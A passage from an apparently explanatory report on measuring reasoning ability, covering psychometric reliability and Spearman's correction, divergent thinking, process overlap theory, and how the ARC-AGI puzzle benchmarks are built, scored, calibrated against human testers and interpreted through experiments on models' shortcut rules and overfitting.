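The low correlation for realistic simulations might reflect a real difference in ability or noisy scores. Psychologists separate the two by estimating reliability, the share of the variation in scores that would persist if they repeated the measurement with equivalent tasks. Open-ended tasks can have low reliability. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analyzed hands-on tests of schoolchildren and military personnel. The children, for example, found out which paper towel absorbed the most water, and marines set up a helicopter landing zone.

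| Test | People | Reliability of one task with one rater | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science experiments | 50 | 0.15 | 23 |
| School mathematics | 105 | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 120 | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 26 | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 0.12 | 35 |

Shavelson and colleagues found that people who did well on one task often did badly on another, even when the tasks came from the same school subject or the same job. This inconsistency accounted for between 48% and 82% of the variation in scores. The raters, by contrast, agreed so well that Shavelson and colleagues thought one trained rater might be enough. However, these raters had detailed scoring guides, and some only had to mark each step right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't establish whether AI graders are as dependable on less structured work.

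When a test is this unreliable, its correlation with anything else will be low. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were free of error:

*corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)*

Suppose a psychologist gives a large group a long puzzle test with a reliability of 0.90 and a single science experiment with a reliability of 0.15, and the scores correlate at 0.30. To correct for the unreliability of both measures, we divide 0.30 by the square root of 0.90 × 0.15, which is 0.367, and get a correlation of 0.82. People who are good at the puzzles are mostly good at experiments too, but one experiment is a very poor measure of who is good at them. Even if the two abilities were identical, we would expect an observed correlation of no more than 0.37. If the same people did 23 experiments instead of one, the reliability would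 rise to 0.80 and the observed correlation to about 0.7.

The correction can also be misleading. Dividing by 0.367 multiplies any uncertainty in the observed correlation by 2.7. If the observed correlation could plausibly be between 0.20 and 0.40, the corrected one could be between 0.54 and 1.09, even though no correlation can exceed 1. The reliability figure also has to cover the right kind of error. If a psychologist calculates it from two raters who marked the same experiment, it will be high, and the correction will ignore the much larger variation between experiments.

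In 1997, Lee Cronbach, who had helped introduce construct validity in 1955, and three colleagues raised a related problem. Most people had done each task only once. A child who did badly on the paper towels experiment might have been bad at it or had a bad day, and the data couldn't show which. Shavelson's group accepted the point in *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*. In the group's earlier data, 26 students had done two experiments in May and again in October. Only 32% of the variation came from students doing consistently better on one experiment than on the other, while 59% came from students whose better experiment changed between May and October.

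Hambrick and colleagues report that the correction raises the average correlation between intelligence and performance on the newest, puzzle-like simulations to 0.72. Stadler's team concluded from such figures that the two abilities are distinct, because the correlation stays below 1 even after correction. Hambrick and colleagues think a fairer test would compare a general factor from many intelligence tests with one from many simulations, and they expect the two factors to correlate very highly.

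### Thinking of new ideas

Tests of divergent thinking have no target answer, unlike simulations, where somebody else sets the target. In the most common test, people have a few minutes to think of uses for an everyday object. Testers count the ideas or have judges rate their originality.

Gerwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants. The average correlation between intelligence and divergent thinking was 0.25 after correction for unreliability, so the two abilities share only about 6% of their variance. The correlation did not differ significantly between tests of fluid intelligence, crystallized intelligence and the general factor.

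Unreliable measurement explains little of the weak correlation between divergent thinking and intelligence. Where a study did not report its tests' reliabilities, Gerwig and colleagues assumed 0.78 for divergent thinking and 0.79 for intelligence. Correcting for unreliability with those figures raises an observed correlation of 0.19 only to 0.24, though the correction would be too small if the reliabilities left out the variation between different kinds of creative task. Wallach and Kogan reported a correlation of 0.09 in 151 children in 1965. When Silvia reanalyzed their data in 2008 with a model that separated ability from measurement error, the correlation rose to 0.22, which is still low.

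How testers ran and scored the test had a larger effect on the correlation between intelligence and creative thinking. The correlation was higher when testers asked people to be creative and scored the originality of their ideas than when they asked for many ideas and counted them. When testers presented the tasks as a game, the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Gerwig and colleagues suspect that people may not try as hard in a game, but the games also had no time limit, which may also have mattered.

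Of all the human evidence, this comes closest to showing that puzzles miss an important ability. But thinking of twenty uses for a brick is a small part of open-ended work. Research also requires people to find out whether their ideas would work, choose between them and spend a month carrying one out, and some of that may depend more on reasoning than coming up with the ideas does.

### Writing an answer instead of choosing one

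Recognizing a right answer may be easier than producing one, which is a concern for any test with an answer key. *Construct Equivalence of Multiple-Choice and Constructed-Response Items* (Rodriguez, 2003) combined 56 correlations between multiple-choice and written-answer scores from 29 studies and corrected them for unreliability. The average correlation was close to 1 when both formats used the same questions, and lower when the questions differed, particularly when the written answers were essays. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) tested 199 eighth-grade students on the same material in three formats. It found little sign that the format changed what the test measured in mathematics, and weak evidence that it did for verbal questions.

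These results show that requiring written answers does not by itself make a test measure something new. A student who writes "42" is still answering a question with one right answer. Essays allow more latitude, and the formats agree less well there, but essay questions usually also cover different content. The lower agreement therefore can't be attributed to format alone, and the same problem arises when comparing a grid puzzle with a freelance project.

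Shavelson and colleagues kept the problems the same and varied the testing method more widely. Their 186 students did two science investigations in four ways: with real equipment while an expert watched, with real equipment and a notebook that an expert later marked, in a computer simulation, and as short-answer questions. The average correlation between two methods was 0.42, and the researchers concluded that "methods do not converge".

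The study's figures support a milder conclusion. The correlation is this low mainly because the students did only two investigations. Consistent differences between students had a variance of 0.84 for overall ability, but only 0.14 for how well particular methods suited particular students. If the students had done very many investigations, the correlation between methods would have been about 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.14) = 0.86. Two investigations are too few to estimate these variances precisely, but the calculation shows that using too few tasks can easily make two tests seem to measure different things.

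### Whether the general factor is a cause

When all the correlations between a set of tests are positive, a general factor can always be extracted from them, so finding one doesn't show why they are positive. Kovacs and Conway therefore reject the inference that the correlations come from a general ability that people use on every test. Such an ability would be the obvious explanation, and a test that correlates highly with the factor would then be a good measure of it.

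Kovacs and Conway propose an alternative, process overlap theory, which holds that each test draws on many separate mental processes. Some of these, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, belong to what psychologists call executive attention, and a wide range of tests need them. Others are useful only for one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Scores on a vocabulary test and a shape-rotation test correlate because the tests share some processes, but no single process is involved in every test. On this view, the general factor summarizes the overlap, much as a price index summarizes prices without causing them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) therefore describe IQ as an index of specific abilities.

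*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) used a simulation to show that a general factor can appear in test scores even when people have no general ability. The simulation gave 1,000 imaginary people random levels on 200 independent processes, divided equally among executive attention, verbal, spatial and fluid reasoning. Each person took nine tests of 100 items. A typical verbal item used about 6 executive processes and 14 verbal ones, while a typical fluid-reasoning item used about 14 executive processes and 6 specific to reasoning. The scores produced a general factor, and fluid reasoning was the ability most closely tied to it, which matches the human data. Raven's may be such a good indicator of the general factor because its matrix puzzles rely heavily on processes that other tests also need.

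In the simulation, strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. The chance of a right answer is the chance that a person's executive processes are good enough multiplied by the chance that their specialized ones are. Someone with a 50% chance on the executive part and a 90% chance on the verbal part gets 45% of verbal items right, and perfect verbal skills would raise this only to 50%. Weak executive processes therefore lower a person's scores on every kind of test.

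The simulation proves that a general factor does not require a general ability, but not that people lack one. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge that statistics alone cannot settle whether they do. They rely on other evidence, such as patients whose brain damage has impaired fluid reasoning but not acquired knowledge, or the reverse. Defenders of a general ability can reply that the damage affects more specific abilities below it. The details of the theory are also uncertain. In the simulation, three types of executive process each contributed separately to the general factor, but when Conway and colleagues reanalyzed three sets of real data, only one type did. They attribute this largely to flaws in how the earlier studies measured attention, which may be right but leaves their account without direct support.

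The dispute affects how far one can trust a single test. If a general ability causes the correlations, puzzles that measure it well should also predict how a person will do on unfamiliar kinds of work. If overlapping processes cause them, a puzzle score predicts performance only on work that uses the same processes. Conway and colleagues conclude that a diverse set of tests is the best measure of intelligence.

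### Why the results may not carry over to machines

On either account, the general factor describes how people differ from one another. As Kovacs and Conway put it, the last survivor of a meteor collision with Earth would still have mental abilities but would have no *g*. The correlations between test scores, from which the factor is derived, are also weaker among people of high ability than among people of low ability, and weaker in recent generations than in earlier ones. If these correlations vary this much within one species, there is little reason to assume that they hold for AI models.

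During the twentieth century, scores on Raven's matrices and similar tests rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Yet at any given time, people who were good at matrices tended to have larger vocabularies. Anyone who had used that correlation to predict vocabulary gains from the rise in matrix scores would have been badly wrong. AI developers could make the same mistake when they compare a new model with last year's, because that is also a comparison over time.

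People's abilities also have common sources that models lack. Human brains share roughly the same design, including a limited working memory that restricts performance on almost every difficult task. Most people who take a given test have had similar schooling, and few have spent months practicing for it. Models have different limits, and training a model on synthetic puzzles, as the 2024 ARC winners did, can raise its puzzle score without making it any better at advising clients.

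The correlations could also be stronger among models than among people. Many models learn from much the same text, and some are versions of the same system. Training a larger model on more data may improve it at everything, so scores on puzzles and professional work would rise together whether or not they require the same abilities. Researchers have also found general factors in the scores of AI models, but they cannot assume that psychology's explanation for the general factor in people applies to models.

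Human norms are therefore a poor way to interpret a model's score. A person who scores in the top 2% on Raven's will probably also do well at other mental tasks, because other people with similar scores have. When a model gets the same number of items right, the human data can't be used to predict how it will do on anything else. Spearman's correction does apply to models, since it is only arithmetic, but the reliabilities have to come from models. Shavelson's group tested children, who remember their first attempt at an experiment. AI researchers can reset a model and give it the same task fifty times, which makes it much easier to tell a bad run from a task the model can't do.

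## How abstraction tests are built and calibrated against people

ARC Prize tests people mainly to get evidence that members of the public can solve its puzzles without training, rather than to compare one person with others, as an IQ score does. If people can solve the puzzles and an AI system can't, ARC Prize infers that the system lacks an ability that people have. The strength of that inference depends on how many people can solve the puzzles, which is hard to tell from ARC Prize's headline figure of 100% for humans.

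### The grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use the same format of example grids and test grids. People see coloured cells and paint their answers on a screen. Language models usually get each grid as an array of whole numbers, each representing a colour.

Chollet originally gave solvers three attempts at each test input, and ARC Prize now gives two. A second attempt helps when the examples fit two rules. In the puzzle with the red line, a solver who couldn't choose between "above and below" and "on both sides" could submit one answer for each rule and get full credit.

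The tasks draw on early ideas that psychologists call core knowledge. Children typically have this knowledge before the age of four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Chollet conceded in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that its exact nature was still an open problem, so ARC might not capture it correctly.

ARC-AGI-1 was vulnerable to brute force. In the first public competition, in 2020, the leading programs searched through combinations of hand-written operations until one fit the examples. The best program solved 20% of the secret tasks, and the teams together solved 49%. The next version, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), has tasks in which several rules interact, because blind search takes far longer when a solution needs more steps. In one task, each shape must be given the colour of the rectangle that has the same number of holes.

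### Keeping the answers secret

A solver who has seen the answers doesn't need to reason, so ARC Prize divides its tasks into sets with different levels of secrecy. Anyone can download the public tasks and train on them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set. It doesn't publish these tasks, but it has to send them to the developers' servers, so they could leak. It uses the fully private set only for competition entries. Entrants submit code, which runs in a sealed environment without internet access.

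Reporting scores on a hidden test set can reveal information about its tasks. The ARC-AGI-1 competitions from 2020 to 2024 all used the same 100 private tasks and showed entrants their scores during each competition. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants saw about 10,000 scores. A team that kept every change that raised its score would gradually fit its program to those tasks without ever seeing one. For ARC-AGI-2, the leaderboard shown during the competition uses 120 semi-private tasks, and ARC Prize calculates the final ranking on 120 other tasks after the competition closes.

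Keeping tasks secret helps less if they closely resemble the public ones, since developers can then train on synthetic puzzles, as the 2024 and 2025 competition winners did. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize argues that the leading commercial models have had similar practice for both grid tests, whether or not their developers intended it. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. The model had probably seen a lot of ARC material, though the trace doesn't show that it had seen the secret tasks or how much the practice raised its score.

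For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize matched the public and private test sets so closely that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point. A public score therefore predicts a private one, but developers know what to practice for. ARC Prize reversed this policy for ARC-AGI-3, which has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The secret games are harder than the public ones and have different mechanics, so practice on the public games helps less, but human results on those games are a poor guide to how people do on the secret ones.

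### How many people solve the grids

Early evidence of how well people solve these tasks was limited. In 2019, Chollet reported only that at least one of three high-IQ testers had solved each task. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every one.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks to 1,729 people recruited online. Most people got five tasks, with three attempts at each. The average success rate was 76.2% on the training tasks and 64.2% on the harder evaluation tasks. With only two attempts, the limit ARC Prize now sets, the evaluation average falls to 60.2%. A third of the people who tried evaluation tasks solved all the ones they were given, and one in six solved none. Many dropped out partway, so the true average on the evaluation tasks could be anywhere from 55.9% to 68.9%. Still, all but 10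 of the 800 tasks were solved by at least one person.

ARC Prize ran its own sessions for ARC-AGI-2, most of them in San Diego. It paid 407 people $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved. They solved 62% of the test grids they tried, typically in a little over two minutes. ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. Between two and ten people tried each task it kept.

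Testing puzzles on people is useful for more than gauging difficulty. Any set of examples fits more than one rule, so a puzzle has a right answer only if people tend to agree on which rule is natural. If two strangers independently produce the same grid, the intended rule probably wasn't arbitrary. But a model that finds a different rule equally consistent with the examples gets no credit, so the score partly reflects how closely a system's choice of rules matches people's.

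The two-solver rule is weaker evidence that a task is easy. If ten people try a task and each has a one in ten chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. If each has a one in five chance, that figure rises to 62%. ARC Prize could therefore have kept some tasks that most people would fail. Across the tasks it kept, people had solved 66% of the test grids they tried.

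Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's results on ARC-AGI-2 and their occupation, mathematical background or self-reported skill at puzzles. They take this as a sign that the test measures general problem-solving and not specialized skill. That inference is doubtful, because scores on human intelligence tests usually correlate with occupation and education. If ARC-AGI-2 measured general ability well, some relationship should have appeared. The study may have been too noisy to detect one, since people worked on different random selections of tasks and described their own backgrounds in a short survey.

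### Games without instructions

In 2019, Chollet suggested a better format than fixed examples. The solver would request new test inputs, propose answers and receive feedback, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 works on a similar principle.

Each of its games has at least six levels. On each turn the player receives the current screen, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, sometimes with a short animation of what just happened. The player responds with one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. Each game uses only some of these actions, and nothing moves until the player acts. The prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and includes no explanation of what winning involves. In the game tu93, for example, the player has to discover that it is in a maze with guards and moving patrols.

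The designers excluded letters, numbers, recognizable pictures such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go" from the games. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. To make sure luck was not enough to win, ARC Prize had programs press buttons at random. It accepted a level only if random play would win no more than once in 10,000 tries, though it let tutorial levels be easier. For example, random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries.

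ARC Prize tried 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game and had to stop after 30 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Developers reworked games that failed this test, using recordings to see where players had got stuck.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* says people and models received identical information. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the content was the same, but people saw pictures while models got each screen as text. One screen contains 4,096 cells, and reading them as text is a different task from looking at a picture. ARC Prize replies that models with a hand-built strategy could win some games through the same interface,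 so reading the screen did not hold them back.

### Relative Human Action Efficiency

A player that keeps trying every button may eventually win, so ARC Prize also scores how few actions a system needs. It calls this measure Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for a single level:

*level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15*

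Here a is the number of actions the AI system took, and h is the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. If the number of these players is even, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts. A level that the system doesn't complete scores zero.

Suppose four people complete the fourth level of a game in 18, 24, 30 and 44 actions. The baseline is 30. A system that takes 40 actions scores (30/40)² = 0.56, and one that takes 60 scores 0.25. Without the square, they would score 0.75 and 0.50. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalize inefficient play more heavily. A system that takes 24 actions would score 1.56, but the cap reduces this to 1.15. A system that takes 28 actions already scores close to the cap, so being much more efficient than people gains it very little.

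When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the baseline h was the second-best player's count, which is 24 in this example, and no level could score above 1. The system that took 40 actions would have scored only 0.36. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median because on at least one level an early guess could determine how many actions a player needed, so the old baseline partly reflected luck. It also raised the cap to 1.15 so that one slow level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. It reports that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

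For a whole game, ARC Prize averages the level scores and weights each by the level's number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. Suppose that the system reaches the cap on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes 40 actions on level 4 and never completes level 5:

*game score = (1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.15 + 3 × 1.15 + 4 × 0.56) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 0.44*

The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels the system completed, here 10/21 or 0.48. This limit would apply if the system had reached the cap on all four levels. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

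RHAE counts only actions that affect the game. A system can reason for an hour between moves, or simulate the game in code, without lowering its score. In Chollet's terms, actions measure experience, but RHAE has no term for prior knowledge. Two systems that take the same number of actions get the same score, even if one of them has practiced on thousands of similar games.

### What "humans score 100%" means

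ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 means that, for each game, at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed all its levels. Different people may have succeeded at different games, and testers got through about nine games in a session, so the figure doesn't describe how any one person would do on the whole benchmark.

Counting a task as solved if anyone in a group solved it raises scores considerably. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, the average success rate on evaluation tasks was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. Similarly, the 2020 programs together solved 49% of the private tasks, although the best one solved only 20%. An AI model's score comes from one system working alone. It is fair to compare that score with a typical person's, or to compare a group of models with a group of people.

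ARC Prize has released recordings of 342 human attempts at the 25 public games. The player completed every level in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Most of the other 12 got close to the end.

OpenAI estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on RHAE. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, since its model had scored only 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's preferred settings. Still, the estimate is plausible because few attempts ended in a complete win. The human average is probably lower on the secret games, which are harder.

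The scoring partly explains why the average falls so far below 100%. People who give up on a level score zero but don't affect its baseline. Even among those who finish, slow players lose more than fast ones gain. If three players take 15, 30 and 60 actions, the baseline is 30 and they score 1.15, 1 and 0.25, which averages 0.80.

A model that scores 100% is therefore far better at these games than the typical tester. ARC Prize interprets this score as matching or beating the median player on every level, but extra credit on some levels can make up for slow play on others. In a six-level game, for example, a system that reached the cap on the first five levels could take 37 actions on the last, against a baseline of 30, and still score 100%. GPT-6 Astra came close to ARC Prize's description in one run, using fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels and about half as many on average.

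### The scores so far

ARC-AGI-1 lasted longest. The best score on its private tasks rose only from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024, before language models that reason at length approached the top of the scale at the end of that year. The later versions saturated faster, as ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's models show:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
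| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% | not yet released |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. GPT-6 reached 99.95% less than six months later, although part of the jump came from a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness.

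Ten entries in ARC Prize's results, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, now share the top score of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the test can no longer rank them. ARC-AGI-3 still separates weaker models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small score 83.9% and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The grids in ARC-AGI-2 and the games in ARC-AGI-3 may therefore require partly different abilities, although the choice of harness could explain some of the gap.

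ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed the 85% threshold for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and the grand prize for that test remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another strong entry, which scored 87.22% and 75.56% on the competition's two public leaderboards. It uses an openly available language model, compressed to run on the competition's limited hardware. In the games, it tests a guess about the rules with a few actions, then records in a file whether the guess held up. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary engineering choices, none decisive.

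Competition entries are tested on tasks that have never left ARC Prize's control, but their developers built them specifically for ARC, so their scores partly reflect the engineers' skill. ARC Prize keeps such systems off its official leaderboard for this reason. The commercial models are general-purpose, but testing them sends the semi-private tasks to their developers' servers, and nobody outside the companies knows how much ARC-like material the models were trained on.

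### What the games leave out

ARC Prize refused to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, consistent with its position at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games' goals are closed-ended because each level has a fixed winning condition and ends when the player meets it. A tax adviser gets no such signal and has to judge when her advice is complete. ARC Prize points out that the games are also deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can learn a lot from a single trial. A researcher who repeats an experiment, by contrast, often gets a different measurement and has to decide whether the difference means anything.

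ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require coming up with new ideas, not just applying known ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger similarly describe the subject of ARC-AGI-4 as open-ended innovation.

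ARC Prize's existing methods would be hard to apply to such tasks. It can compare a grid with an answer key or check whether a player has won a game, but nobody can write an answer key for an invention that doesn't exist yet. The two-solver rule would also be hard to satisfy, since few members of the public could invent something new in a 90-minute session. If many answers are acceptable, ARC Prize will need graders or an automatic check that works on solutions its designers did not foresee.

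## Experiments on what a high abstraction score means

The best models now score close to 100% on all three ARC-AGI tests, but a score measures only whether the answers were right. A model can produce the right grid by finding the intended rule, exploiting a coincidence in the examples, or drawing on practice with similar puzzles. It can also fail for reasons that have little to do with finding rules, such as misreading an image. Researchers have tried to separate these possibilities by keeping the puzzle the same and changing how the solver sees, answers or remembers it.

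The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute ran two of the most detailed experiments. Both rely on a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what someone does on a test, and competence, which is the ability the test is supposed to reveal. *On Evaluating Abstraction and Analogy in Humans and Machines* makes the general case for this approach, arguing that evaluators should not only count right answers but also check how a system solves the task and whether it still succeeds when the task varies.

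### The rules behind right answers

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule they had found as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-style test grids that were designed to be easy for people and cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". For comparison, they used data from an earlier study in which people recruited online had solved the same puzzles and described their rules.

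In one puzzle, the input is a row of colours and the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude received the colours as numbers. Its rule was to find the numbers that appeared least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fit every example and gave the right answer. For a row of 2, 5, 8, both rules pick 5. But if the row is 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2 and Claude's rule still picks 5. The number for each colour is arbitrary, so Claude had found a real pattern that had nothing to do with the concept of a middle.

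The researchers called rules like this "correct-unintended". They classified every other rule they could interpret as either capturing the intended concept or not fitting the examples. With text input and access to Python, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. Of o3's right answers, 20.9% came with a correct-unintended rule and another 6.3% with a rule that did not fit the examples. The combined share was about 28% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

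The human figure and the size of the gap are uncertain because the researchers could not classify 19% of the rules that people gave for right answers. If all of those rules had been shortcuts, the human share of shortcuts would have been 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since many of the unclassified answers were missing or unclear. People also saw pictures while the models saw numbers, and nobody has tested whether people would use numerical shortcuts if they saw numbers too.

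A model's stated rule may not be the one it used to solve the puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that the rule matched the model's grid in more than 90% of cases, including those where the grid was wrong. This makes the rules reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, though a model could still have found the grid one way and described it another. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, its rule fell into the same group all three times in only about 55% of cases. The overall share of rules in each group barely changed, so the shares are better evidence of a model's tendencies than of how it solves a particular puzzle.

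### When a low score hides the right rule

The same study found the opposite error when the models received the puzzles as images. o3's accuracy fell to 29.2% with Python and 5.6% without it. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong. o3 still stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the image puzzles. Gemini produced the right grid for 5.8% of them but stated the intended rule for 23.5%.

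The published percentages also imply that o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of the text puzzles. When the puzzles were given as images instead of text, its accuracy fell by 46 points, but its rate of finding the intended rule fell by only 17. Most of the drop in accuracy came from other parts of the task, such as reading the grid and drawing the answer. Using o3's accuracy to measure rule-finding would therefore overestimate that ability with text and underestimate it with images.

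Claude's score on the text puzzles rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in the wrong format, for example with commas between the rows. In all these cases, the testing method affects scores enough to change how a model compares with people.

The study shows that accuracy alone could not have revealed how often o3 used unintended rules. The models it tested date from 2025 and are far weaker than current ones, so it does not show how often GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2 uses such rules.

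### Practice with the benchmark

Overfitting usually means that a model memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones. Keeping test puzzles secret guards against that, but a model can still gain from practice on similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues call this "knowledge overfitting" in their report on the 2025 competition.

*ARC-AGI-3* explains how a developer could give a model such practice. The model writes new puzzles in the ARC format and tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then repeats the process, potentially with millions of puzzles. Most secret puzzles would then be similar to ones the model had practiced, so it would need to work out less for itself.

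Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without being prompted to, which suggests that models have practised on ARC-style tasks. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this practice raised scores.

An experiment by Beger and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a model's score depends on the symbols used to write the puzzles. They replaced the ten digits in ARC's text grids with ten other symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1, and changed nothing else. A solver who reasons about shapes and colours should do equally well with either set. Over two runs on the public evaluation puzzles, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

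The researchers conclude that GPT-5.2 had overfitted to the usual code because it was trained on ARC puzzles. But the score might also have dropped because models encounter far more grids of numbers, in tables and spreadsheets, than grids of punctuation marks, which could make any puzzle harder in the new code. Making the same substitution in a number puzzle unrelated to ARC would help separate the two explanations. In either case, GPT-5.2 still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in a code it had probably never been trained on, so familiarity with the digits explains only part of its score.

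Very small systems can earn moderate scores on ARC. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and no training before the test. It learns each puzzle from scratch and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. The Tiny Recursive Model, with seven million parameters, reaches 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither system can read a sentence, so it is possible to solve a large share of ARC-AGI-1 without the breadth that people usually associate with general intelligence.

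### Using a rule in five ways

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than apply it once. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Besides the standard puzzle, each model had to do five things with the rule:

- write a program that carries it out;
- judge which of five new examples follow it;
- make up a new example;
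- repair an example that breaks it;
- work backward from an output to a possible input.

In the puzzle with the red line and the cyan diamond, working backward would mean recovering the line from the finished diamond. Programs that implement each rule checked the answers. The researchers also wrote 50 puzzles that no model could have seen in training. The table shows the percentage of puzzles each model solved, averaged over two runs.

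| Model | Public puzzles: standard answer | Public puzzles: all five uses | New puzzles: standard answer | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

Part of the drop occurs because succeeding on all five uses is harder than succeeding on one. Gemini's success rates on the five uses ranged from 76% to 88%. If successes on different uses were independent, it would have passed all five on only 40% of the puzzles. It passed all five on 58%, so its failures were concentrated on particular puzzles. The study also has no human scores for the five uses, so it is unknown how far below 100% an ordinary person would score.

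The change in ranking is harder to dismiss. Kimi had the lowest standard score but passed all five uses almost twice as often as MiniMax. Gemini and Claude had nearly the same standard score but differed by 21 points in how often they passed all five uses. Models with similar ARC scores can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do with the same rules.

Each use of a rule took place in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again every time, and it did not always succeed. The experiment therefore does not quite test whether a model can reuse a rule after inferring it once. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were the same. To allow for this inconsistency, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials that tried five different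 uses once each, and in 20.2% of trials that repeated a single use five times. Repetition alone reveals most of the failures, though varying the use does reveal some more.

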